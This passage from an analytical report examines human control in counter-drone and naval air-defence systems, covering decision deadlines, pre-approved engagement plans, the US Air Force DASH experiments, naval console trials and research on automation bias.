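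Early advice is also more likely to change. In the first example, suppose the computer revises the second drone's value as its predicted impact point moves. At a value of 2.8, the best plan is to fire both weapons at the first drone, with an expected loss of 3.30 compared with 3.34 for splitting them. At 2.9, splitting them is better, with an expected loss of 3.37 compared with 3.40. The recommendation for weapon A would change each time the value moved between these two figures, even though the plans' expected losses differ by only about 1%, and an operator halfway through checking one plan would have to start again.

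A simple remedy is to keep the displayed plan until another is better by a set margin, perhaps 10%. The margin should apply only to the choice of weapon. New evidence that a target may be friendly should interrupt the operator immediately, however little it changes the calculation.

Another risk is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A recommended weapon implies that the track is a target, even if the computer has only worked out which launcher can reach it. An operator who sees "interceptor 3" beside an unknown track may look at the camera picture for signs of a hostile drone. Anchoring is related to over-reliance on automation, but it can affect even an operator who checks every recommendation carefully.

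The display could reduce anchoring by showing the deadline first and hiding the recommended weapon until the operator has entered an identity for the track. The computer can calculate the pairing in the meantime, so this need not take any longer. Trials would need to show whether it works with real crews.

Early firing can also waste interceptors, because some tracks later turn away or prove harmless. A crew can avoid some of this waste by preparing a weapon early and delaying the order to fire. But once the 5-second launch is over, a missile that cannot return is used up, whether or not the target was real.

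### One recommendation, a ranked list or a plan approved in advance

A single recommendation is the quickest to read, and it works well when one plan is clearly best. The operator approves it or looks for another, but can't see what the computer rejected or how close the choice was. In the first example, the operator can learn little from the total of 4.3 without also seeing the 6.2 for the obvious plan.

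A ranked list shows those alternatives, but reading it takes time. If comparing three plans adds 10 seconds to each judgement, the operator with five drones decides at seconds 30, 60 and 90, and makes only two decisions before the deadline. The alternatives also have to differ in ways that matter. Three plans that use neighbouring launchers of the same type add reading without offering a real choice. Ranked lists therefore suit slower decisions, such as where to place the remaining interceptors before the next attack.

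A third approach is for a commander to approve a plan before the attack. At the airbase, the plan might allow interceptor drones to engage any track that comes from the north below 300 metres, flies slower than 60 metres per second and gives no IFF reply. It might expire at 02:00 and allow the use of at most six interceptors. The commander can spend an hour on the plan and consult people who know the flight schedule, which an operator with 20 seconds to decide cannot do.

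The situation may change after the commander has approved the plan, so the approval should lapse automatically when any condition behind it stops being true. If a friendly helicopter takes off, the IFF equipment fails or the sixth interceptor leaves its launcher, each remaining track then needs its own approval. A warning on the screen would not be enough, because a busy operator might miss it while the system went on firing.

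The system also has to detect the change. On the Gettysburg, for example, a plan that depended on working IFF and on all friendly jets having landed would have stayed in force, because the crew believed both conditions were met. A safer plan would require regular confirmation, such as a message from the carrier every five minutes that no aircraft are due back. The plan would lapse if the carrier reported that aircraft were due back, or if the message did not arrive, even because of a broken link.

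This makes lapses more common, and some will come at bad moments. Jamming at the start of a raid could cancel the plan just as five drones appear, leaving the operator with five separate decisions. A commander can limit the damage by dividing the plan into sectors so that a fault in one does not cancel the rest. The plan should also specify what happens to interceptors already in the air if it is cancelled.

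How much a person decides under such a plan depends on its last step. If the system fires at anything that fits the description, the commander has approved a class of target, and the system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under US policy. If the computer groups the five drones and the operator must approve the group before the system fires, the operator has selected specific targets. Spending 40 seconds on the whole group would leave 45 seconds before the deadline. One of the five could be a friendly drone, so the console should let the operator remove one track without rejecting the others.

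Officials have considered the first kind of plan for years. In ASDNews' February 2021 report *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. He added that one would want a system to offer solutions as fast as possible, or to "operate within a set of parameters", against swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones.

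### When the deadline passes without a decision

In semi-automatic mode, the system should keep holding fire if the operator misses the deadline. The operator may have been busy, doubted the track or never seen it, and the system cannot determine which. Only commanders should authorize automatic fire, and they should do so in advance.

The system should withdraw the expired recommendation, because an "approve" button still active at second 100 would launch an interceptor too late to meet the drone at a safe distance. It should then look for a weapon with a later deadline, such as a jammer or a gun close to the target, and offer that with its own countdown. If there is none, it should pass the track to another unit that can still act and warn people in the drone's path to take cover.

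The log should distinguish "refused" from "no decision". After an attack, investigators will examine the operator's judgement if the operator refused to fire at a drone. If the deadline passed while the operator was handling four other drones, they should look at staffing and at how early the recommendation arrived.

A warning before the deadline would also help, but a countdown adds pressure, and an operator with three seconds left may approve a shot just to stop the alarm. The warning should come while the operator still has time for a full judgement, which in the example means by second 65.

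### The DASH experiments

The best-known recent tests of machine-generated options are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. The Air Force ran three in Las Vegas in 2025. In each, software teams worked alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, and built tools for one part of the managers' job.

The first took place in April. According to MilitarySpot, four companies and an in-house team worked with American and Canadian battle managers in simulated combat. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported the Air Force's claim that the tools made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

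DASH 2, held that summer, is the closest to the assignment problem. Its task, "match effectors", was to choose the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Six companies and an in-house team watched crews work unaided and had two weeks to build their tools. The organisers then compared crews working alone with crews using the software. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds.

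Breaking Defense calculates this as a 400-fold difference in speed. That figure is based on the number of plans, but a crew can carry out only one plan per strike. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At five seconds each, an operator would need 25 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The software could rank them by the commander's intent, as DefenseScoop reports, but the operator would then depend on the ranking.

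Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official release, that the software was about as accurate as people. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised that to more than 90%. Claude was more cautious and said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software paired with a target in cloudy weather. He expected later versions to fix such errors but thought a person would still have to check the plans and make the decision.

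Checking need not cancel out the gain in speed. If an operator took 10 seconds to check each of ten plans, the whole process would take less than two minutes, compared with 16 for the unaided crew. But in 10 seconds a person can overlook clouds that make an infrared weapon a bad choice, especially if the plan otherwise looks sensible. The published results do not include how often operators caught the bad plans, which would be the more useful measure.

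DASH 3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel, covered broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans workable, compared with 48% of the human plans.

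The gap in quality is striking, but the conditions favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar data, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up and reformatted all the data for its software beforehand.

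The simulation also lacked weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure therefore does not show that the software had solved the kind of problem Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating plans was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

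For air defence, DASH is good evidence that software can produce options much faster than people. It is weaker evidence about decisions with an 85-second deadline, because the crews were solving planning problems over many minutes.

The series continued after 2025. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a two-week experiment that compared runs with and without the companies' tools and changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario. Changing the rules this way is a useful test for any plan approved in advance. The researchers concluded that a well-designed tool can free some of an operator's attention, but the release includes no figures.

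### Human approval in the 2026 programmes

Counter-drone trials in 2026 focused more on connecting equipment. From April to the end of May, soldiers in Lithuania tested counter-drone systems with AI-enabled command software during Project Flytrap, according to the U.S. Army's *Defeating the swarm*. The wider NATO effort behind the project aims to rank threats, assign the most cost-effective countermeasure and coordinate engagement authority faster than operators could on their own, according to Army Recognition.

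In September, US Northern Command held its Falcon Peak exercise in the Arizona desert. At least 20 vendors had to connect their sensors and weapons to a single command system, Anduril's Lattice (Vincent, 2026, *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*). Common software should make it easier to recommend a weapon from any manufacturer. Vincent does not specify who had to approve each shot.

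Purchasing documents are more explicit about approval, though they differ. In late 2024, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, sought software that would let one operator manage many drones at once. DefenseScoop's *DIU confronting C2 challenge for counter-drone phase of Replicator* quotes the DIU's warning that a single operator "may be overwhelmed". The software had to handle at least 2,000 tracks, create engagement plans automatically, pair weapons with targets and "be able to operate autonomously if needed". The quoted passages do not specify when autonomous operation would be needed or who would decide.

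The same office took a different approach in a 2026 request for software that helps gunners recognise drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement* specifies that the product "must have human-in-the-loop functionality" and reduce the operator's workload. It also requires the gun to go back to working as it did before if the software fails, which keeps a failed aid from disabling the weapon.

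"Functionality" means only that the gun must be able to work with a person in the loop. It leaves open whether the gun must always work that way and what the person has to decide, so pressing a trigger after the software has chosen the target might be enough to meet the requirement.

Some companies are removing steps from the human role. Terrill describes three versions of an interceptor drone from the American start-up Powerus. A pilot flies the first by hand, as most Ukrainian interceptor crews do. The second launches towards a drone detected by radar, but a person must carry out the final attack. The third, which the company unveiled in October 2026 and calls fully autonomous, launches on the radar's cue and can detect and strike the target itself.

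The second version lets the operator decide late, when the interceptor is already on its way and the target is close enough to see. This avoids much of the conflict between firing early and identifying the target well. But steering the final attack takes skill and attention, so one person probably cannot do it for five drones at once. An interceptor that flew the whole route itself and waited for approval just before impact would take less of the operator's time, but it would need a reliable link at that moment and a safe way to break off if no approval came.

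The 2026 request for gunners' software leaves very little time for any of this. It specifies detection at about 600 metres and engagement no closer than about 100. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers those 500 metres in under 17 seconds, less than the 20 seconds the operator in the example needed to judge a single track. In that time, a gunner can confirm that the object is a drone and that the gun is pointing at it, but probably can't tell whose drone it is.

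## Console and workflow designs tested with operators

An operator with 17 seconds to judge a drone should not have to spend them looking for the right window. A better console can take over clerical tasks, highlight the most important track, or pass some of the work to someone else. Two US Navy projects and a Dutch one built consoles to do this and tested them with naval crews. The trials took place in the 1990s and 2000s, so the hardware is obsolete, but designers of counter-drone consoles still recommend many of the same ideas.

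### TADMUS: evidence for and against an identity

The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, because a congressional investigation had suggested that stress may have played a part. The researchers first watched experienced crews use existing displays in simulated coastal missions. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers confused track 7003 with 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

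The researchers then built a prototype for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes its displays. One plots a track's height against its distance from the ship, including its past path, so nobody has to remember whether it is climbing. Another shows each planned response, such as a warning or jamming, as a bar running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would work. A pointer marks where the track is now.

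The part of the display most relevant to friendly fire, called "basis for assessment", lists the evidence for and against each possible assessment of a track, and the assumptions an officer has to make to accept it. For an unknown aircraft near an airbase, the evidence for "threat" might be that it gives no IFF reply and is outside every approved route, while the evidence against might be that it is flying slowly and emits no military radar signals. One assumption would be that the aircraft is armed, which a friendly pilot could check by flying over to look. People tend to collect evidence for their first explanation, and this display shows them the contrary evidence without their having to search for it.

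Eight expert teams each worked through four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous tracks, two with the prototype beside their usual displays and two without it. At set times the researchers asked which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. The difference late in a scenario was not significant, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged less sensor data by voice.

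This is good evidence that the displays helped, because the participants were experts and each team was compared with itself. It is weaker evidence that the displays prevent mistaken shots. Officers rated the evidence display highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but those ratings are opinions, and the researchers could not test the displays separately. Morrison and colleagues also conclude that workload fell, although they report no direct measure of it. Fewer voice messages might mean less work, or only that officers were reading on the displays what they used to ask for by voice.

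### The Multi-Modal Watchstation: a queue of prepared tasks

The TADMUS prototype helped officers understand a track, and the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a US Navy console project of the late 1990s, also prepared much of the work that followed. As Osga (2003) describes in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations*, the software detected preset events, drafted the report, query or warning each one called for, and added the task to an on-screen queue. The operator read the draft beside the supporting information, then approved, delayed or cancelled it, or passed it to a colleague. The console confirmed when a message had gone out, so operators didn't have to remember whether they had sent it.

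The order of such a queue affects whether an operator can judge every track in time. Suppose two tracks need 20 seconds of judgement each. The more dangerous one must be decided within 45 seconds and the other within 25. An operator who takes the more dangerous track first finishes the other at 40 seconds, 15 seconds too late. Taking them in order of deadline gets both done in time. If there isn't time for both, the order must also account for danger, because someone has to choose which track to give up. The watchstation's track list used a simple priority based on identity.

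The Navy compared eight crews of nine on existing Aegis equipment with eight crews of five on the new consoles. Six of the smaller crews had a basic version and two had the full set of aids. Brockett, Scott-Nash and Pharmer, in *Verifying and Validating the Aegis Air Defense Warfare Human Performance Model*, describe the scenario as an easier hour followed by a harder one, with more than 80 air tracks. One of them, track 132, gradually showed signs of hostile intent and then attacked. Osga reports how the crews handled it:

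| What the crew did | Nine people, existing equipment | Five people, new consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the telling changes in its movement | 1 of 8 crews | 8 of 8 crews |
| Issued queries or warnings | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Engaged the anti-ship missile after the attack | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Osga considered the samples too small for statistical tests of the crews' highly variable results. The first row is hard to attribute to chance, though, because if the two groups were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 700 experiments. But track 132 was only one of 25 critical events, and the groups differed in size as well as equipment. Almost every crew eventually engaged the missile, so the new consoles mainly gave crews more warning.

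Crews took 30% less time to report a new track. According to Brockett and colleagues, the new software identified tracks automatically, and the crew's remaining task of verifying those identities was "negligible". This is a concern because part of the work saved was the judgement that separates a friendly aircraft from a target. A useful further test would be to feed in wrong identities and count how many the crews catch.

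The researchers measured workload in three ways. These are the changes in the average for each crew member when crews moved to the new consoles:

| Who gave the ratings | Easier hour | Harder hour |
|---|---|---|
| Crew members, about themselves | −17% | −7% |
| Team leaders | −10% | +4% |
| Expert observers | −36% | −28% |

The observers' figures deserve the least weight because the observers knew which console they were watching and the old equipment had been tested a year earlier. By all three measures, the benefit was smaller in the harder hour, when a crew needs it most.

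Working from a queue may also make it harder for operators to understand the wider situation. Operators in another air-defence experiment with a task manager may have had some difficulty with this, though they liked a timeline of recommended tasks and past actions.

The watchstation was also meant to let a busy operator pass any task to any other console. This works only if the evidence moves with the task. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) uses the term "distributed situation awareness" for understanding that a crew holds collectively. Each person may know only part of the situation, but the group must know all of it and share what it knows. In 1988, the captain of the frigate Sides judged that Flight 655 was not a threat, but that judgement never reached the Vincennes.

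### Dutch trials of adaptive automation

A fixed division of labour leaves operators with too little to do in quiet hours and too much in an attack. *Adaptive automation* changes the division as the load changes. de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe a Dutch system that does this track by track. Its computer continuously makes its own assessment of every track and stores it separately from the operator's. The system then has four levels:

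- **Advice:** the operator can look up the computer's assessment.
- **Consent:** the computer also alerts the operator when the two assessments differ.
- **Veto:** the computer acts on its own assessment and tells the operator, who can intervene.
- **System:** the computer takes over the task entirely.

"Consent" is a confusing name here, because elsewhere it usually means that a system waits for permission before acting.

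As the workload rises, the computer takes over more tracks, and it returns them when the workload falls. A separate check detects individual tracks that the operator has missed, such as one that is still unidentified when it reaches a critical distance from the ship. The crew can also set limits in advance, for example by letting the computer handle airliners that keep to their routes but reserving every unknown track approaching the ship for a person. But van Diggelen and colleagues argue that control exercised in advance works only when the person giving the instructions has correctly anticipated the conditions in which the machine will act.

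The Dutch researchers first checked whether they could predict workload from the number and type of tracks. Eighteen university students worked through scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved as if hostile. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly with each increase. The result supports using the number and type of tracks to decide when to help operators, but the study did not test the help itself.

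In the second experiment, four Dutch warfare officers and four assistants defended a simulated ship in scenarios of about 20 minutes, with and without adaptive automation. They performed clearly better with it but reported no difference in workload. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an efficiency gain of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated scenarios.

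It also reports no negative side effects, but a trial with eight people can easily miss a rare one. If an aid caused one wrongful engagement in every 20 runs, there would still be a 44% chance of seeing none in 16 runs. A computer that identifies tracks quickly will also shorten the queue even if some of the identities are wrong, so greater efficiency does not imply greater accuracy.

In the runs without adaptive automation, smuggling scenarios produced more ambiguous tracks, slower responses and a longer backlog than conventional warfare scenarios, but participants did not rate them as more demanding. de Greef and Arciszewski think people kept their effort comfortable by watching a smaller area and accepting the risk of leaving other tracks unidentified. One participant said his rating should have been five, the maximum, for much of the time because he had not finished the work. A warning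 based on operators' own reports of overload may therefore come far too late, and the size of the backlog is probably a better trigger.

### Alerts and measures for counter-drone consoles

Recent advice for counter-drone consoles overlaps a good deal with this older work. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, draw on European trials of systems from several manufacturers. They recommend grouping alerts by track, limiting repeats, and ranking alerts by severity and confidence. Selecting a track should also point a camera at it and show the latest picture, recent movement and any radio identification together. A replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds would help an operator who had looked away.

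Merging alerts can greatly reduce how often the operator is interrupted. If a radar, a radio receiver and a camera all detect one drone and each repeats its alert every ten seconds, the operator gets 18 alerts a minute. A merged alert would appear once and interrupt again only if something important changed. However, merging may combine two drones flying close together into one alert, so the display should show how many objects each sensor detects.

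Doroftei and colleagues would keep alerts unobtrusive if either severity or confidence is low. That suits a doubtful report of a hobby drone but not of an attack. If an attack would cause a loss of 100 units and has a 30% chance of being real, the expected loss is 30. A nuisance drone that would cause a loss of 5 units and is 95% certain has an expected loss of 4.75. The console should rank the possible attack first and clearly mark it as uncertain.

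The paper also proposes measures for comparing consoles:

- *Time to acknowledge* runs from an alert to the operator's acknowledgement.
- *Time to camera tracking* runs from selecting a track to having a sensor on it.
- *Time to verification* runs from the first alert to a verified decision that the object is harmless or a threat.
- *False alarm rate* indicates how well the console protects the operator from needless alerts.
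- *Continuity under load* is the number of tracks a console can handle before it responds too slowly.

Doroftei and colleagues write that these proposed measures "proved discriminative" in trials, meaning that they could distinguish better designs from worse ones, but give no participant numbers, comparisons or figures to support this. Most of the measures also give better scores for speed, so an operator who acknowledges every alert without reading it would score very well on the first. Testers should therefore also count how often operators call a friendly drone hostile and how many planted errors they catch.

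The US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments compared crews with and without software, but the task was generating plans, so the results provide little evidence of how quickly a console helps someone verify a track.

### A workflow from saturation warning to authorisation

These ideas can be combined into one workflow, for example at an airbase with weapons in semi-automatic mode, a crew leader and two operators, one of whom normally does other work. The workflow would still need its own trials, because designs that help separately may interfere with each other.

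The design starts with a saturation warning. The computer sorts the tracks by decision deadline and keeps a running total of the judgement time they need. If the total at any track exceeds the time left before that track's deadline, one operator cannot judge them all in time. For example, if five drones each need 20 seconds and share a deadline at second 85, the totals are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The fifth total exceeds 85, so the computer can warn the crew at second 0 instead of second 80, when the operator would reach the fifth drone.

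| Step | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation warning | Compares the work due with the time left | The crew leader calls in the second operator or asks another unit for help |
| Routine tracks | Merges alerts, sends IFF queries and follows friendly traffic that meets set rules | The crew leader sets the rules beforehand and can withdraw them |
| Sharing | Gives each remaining track one owner and sorts by deadline | Operators can hand a track back |
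| Identification | Aims the camera and lists the evidence for, against and missing, with its age and source | The owner decides what the object is |
| Pairing | Recommends a weapon after the owner has entered an identity | The owner accepts it or picks another |
| Authorisation | Shows the mode and the effect of the next action, and checks custody and the deadline | The owner fires or refuses |
| Follow-up | Confirms the launch, records it and tracks the result | The owner aborts if necessary and possible, or considers another shot |

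The computer may propose the label "hostile", but only a person can enter it. When both operators are working, one judges three drones by the 60-second mark and the other judges two by the 40-second mark, so they make all five decisions before the deadline.

The authorisation step needs a control that shows what it will do. Before the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the tactical director ordered the launchers made ready without realising that this would fire a missile. The computer could have predicted this by checking which launch conditions were still unmet. If launcher readiness is the only unmet condition, the control should read "Make ready: this will fire at track 12" and require the same authority as any other shot. The three naval trials did not test such a control separately, but the case for it is strong because it would address the misunderstanding in that accident.

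#### A lost data link

Suppose the data link fails at second 20, when the operators have judged two of the five drones. The computer had been following 12 friendly aircraft under the routine rules. Eight still answer IFF, but the link was the only current evidence that the other four were friendly, so the crew takes those four back.

The crew now has seven tracks to judge, which will take 140 seconds of work, but the two operators have only 130 seconds between them before second 85. They can still cope because the four aircraft are not approaching the base and have no firing deadline. In semi-automatic mode, nobody will shoot at these aircraft while they wait. The console should show them as "friendly, unconfirmed" and keep the three drones at the top of the queue, so that the operators can finish judging the drones by second 60. If one of the four aircraft turns towards the base, it should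 get a deadline too.

The same fault could be far more dangerous in automatic mode. If the system's criteria allowed it to fire at aircraft without a current friendly identity, the crew would have to deal with those four aircraft first.

#### Two urgent targets at once

If two drones appear at close range, each with 25 seconds left for a decision, one operator has time to judge only one of them. Two operators can judge both within 20 seconds if they don't open the same track, so each track needs a single owner. The computer should assign urgent tracks immediately, because discussing who takes which could easily use up the five spare seconds.

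While both operators concentrate on their own drones, the crew leader has to watch everything else. If a third drone had the same deadline, the leader would have to either judge it and lose the overview or let its deadline pass. The crew would need earlier detection, more people, a weapon with a later deadline or a plan a commander had approved in advance, because no screen layout can solve this problem.

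#### A wrong identity

If a returning friendly drone's transponder fails, the computer may propose that the drone is hostile. The list of evidence against that identity should include the patrol schedule, which shows a drone due back on the same route. An operator who sees this has good reason to call the patrol before firing.

The workflow is less reliable when most of the evidence is misleading. For the British Tornado in 2003, the list would have shown a flight path that fitted a missile and no IFF reply. It could also have shown that one IFF mode was unchecked and that the Patriot crew had no direct link to headquarters. This might have made the crew doubt the computer, but they had only about a minute and believed a missile was coming at them, so it is hard to say whether they would have held fire.

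The crew could miss the opposite mistake entirely. If the computer treats an attacking drone as routine friendly traffic, no operator will open its evidence list. One remedy, suggested by the Dutch safety net, is to send a person any track that comes within a set distance of the base without strong, current proof of identity, whatever its label. This will give an already busy crew some friendly aircraft to check, so the crew leader has to choose the distance carefully.

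### Smaller crews and simulated attacks

A console that saves work can make a crew safer or let a commander shrink it. The Multi-Modal Watchstation was meant to help shrink crews. Osga writes that the Navy wanted to cut the crew of a planned class of ships from 350 to 95, and Brockett and colleagues describe the aim for air-defence teams as a 50% reduction in size with equal performance and less work. The trial did not test crews of nine on the new consoles, so it can't show how much safer the Navy could have made air defence by keeping the full team.

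Removing an operator can cancel the workload benefit of a better console. For example, if two operators share four decisions a minute and each decision takes 20 seconds, each operator is busy 67% of the time. If a new console cuts each decision to 12 seconds, that falls to 40%. But if a commander then removes one operator, the other is busy 80% of the time, more than with the old console, and nobody else is there to take the second of two urgent targets.

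These trials all used simulated attacks, which limits what they can show. Participants knew they were in a test, probably expected something to happen, and could not kill anyone by mistake. A real crew may watch harmless traffic for weeks before an attack. Dense scenarios lasting 20 minutes or two hours are a sensible way to study overload, but they are a poor test of whether a bored operator will notice the first warning.

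Training also complicates the comparison. The watchstation crews were already air defence experts and practised on the new consoles for about six to eight hours before the full team tests. Longer practice might have improved their results, but a less experienced crew might have done worse. TADMUS researchers recognised that training and displays could affect each other. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, sets out plans to develop guidelines for combining them.

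A more useful trial for air defence would give both groups the same crew size and equal practice. It would include long quiet periods, friendly aircraft with broken transponders and a few aircraft that the computer misidentifies. Researchers could then count the attackers that got through and the friendly aircraft that the crew shot down, as well as the seconds saved.

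## When operators follow the machine too readily

An operator may accept the computer's label for a track without reading the evidence against it, even when the console lists that evidence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its lack of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two errors that result. In an error of *commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly drone that the computer labelled hostile. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by ignoring an attacking drone that the computer treated as routine traffic.

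Omissions are harder to guard against. To catch a missed attacker, the operator would have to recheck tracks the computer has dismissed, which is the work the automation was supposed to save.

### Other reasons for the same mistake

An operator might approve a shot at a returning friendly drone even though the patrol schedule on the same screen shows that one is due back. The log would look the same whether automation bias or something else caused the error.

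The operator may have had good reason to trust the computer. If the computer is right on 95% of such tracks, the operator alone is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent, then the odds that the computer is right when they disagree are (0.95 × 0.20) to (0.05 × 0.80), or 4.75 to 1. Following it would be correct in about 83% of disagreements. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example of justified trust. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Catapult launches are much alike, so past performance is a good guide to the next one, but a computer's good record on ordinary air traffic is weak evidence of how it will perform under heavy jamming.

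The operator may also have been obeying orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if an organisation instructs troops, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decisions, not from operator bias.

The operator may also have had no time to look at the schedule. An operator with 17 seconds may know that the check is unfinished. A trial could separate these causes by giving the same operator another minute or by changing the orders. If the operator has time, is free to refuse and still doesn't look, automation bias is the likely explanation. Accident investigators can't rerun the event, so they often have to guess the cause.

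### Why rarer failures are harder to catch

Suppose it takes 10 seconds to check a label. If the computer gets one label in five wrong, an operator who checks them all finds an error every 50 seconds on average. If it gets one in 100 wrong, finding an error takes an average of 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, so a busy operator will check less often. The operator also may not know what an error looks like, because at one error in 100, someone who trains on 50 tracks has a 61% chance of never seeing one.

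A more reliable computer usually lets fewer errors through, but it can let more through if operators miss a larger share of them. Over 1,000 tracks, a computer that is 95% reliable makes 50 errors. If operators miss 30% of them, 15 get through. A computer that is 98% reliable makes only 20 errors, but if operators miss 90% of them, 18 get through. More get through because the share that operators miss has tripled, while the number of errors has fallen by only 60%.

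Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. They add that current AI's errors are often plausible, so operators may not get the warning that an obviously absurd answer would give.

### Experiments with imperfect advice

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested the effect of reliability in 2007, using a simulated ground battle. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the experiment. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. They had one of four kinds of help:

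- a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances, but no ranking
- a ranked list of all the pairings
- the three best pairings
- the single best pairing

The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was right, it made decisions more accurate, and the single best pairing helped most. When it was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the unranked list. The fall was larger with the 80% aid than with the 60% aid. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury found a similar effect in an air-defence task, where imperfect advice did more harm when the computer recommended an identity than when it only gave information about the target.

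Showing operators several options does not by itself protect them from bad advice, since people followed a bad ranking about as readily as a single bad answer. An unranked list worked better, and Parasuraman and his co-authors think this was because people still had to weigh the options themselves and could see the underlying data.

Withholding recommendations can lead to worse decisions, though. Suppose that operators who see a recommendation decide correctly 95% of the time when the computer is right and 30% when it is wrong, while operators who see an unranked list decide correctly 85% and 75% of the time. If the computer is right 80% of the time, the two groups do about equally well, at 82% and 83%. If it is right 95% of the time, operators with the recommendation do clearly better, at 92% compared with 85%. The case for withholding it then depends on how bad the rare failures are, and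 is strong if they include shooting down an airliner.

#### A survey in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to follow a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst offered an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the person could then change their answer.

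People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The experiment measured how often respondents switched answers after receiving advice, and switching to a correct answer is a sensible use of advice. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who can barely do a task have little to lose by taking advice. The curve is therefore decent evidence that familiarity with AI affects reliance on it, but not that people with a moderate background in AI make the most mistakes.

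#### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

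The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. The difference in bias remained after adjusting for this, but the experiment can't show whether training caused it, because West Point selects its students and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the same description made almost no difference to the public. This is a more direct sign of the cadets' good judgement.

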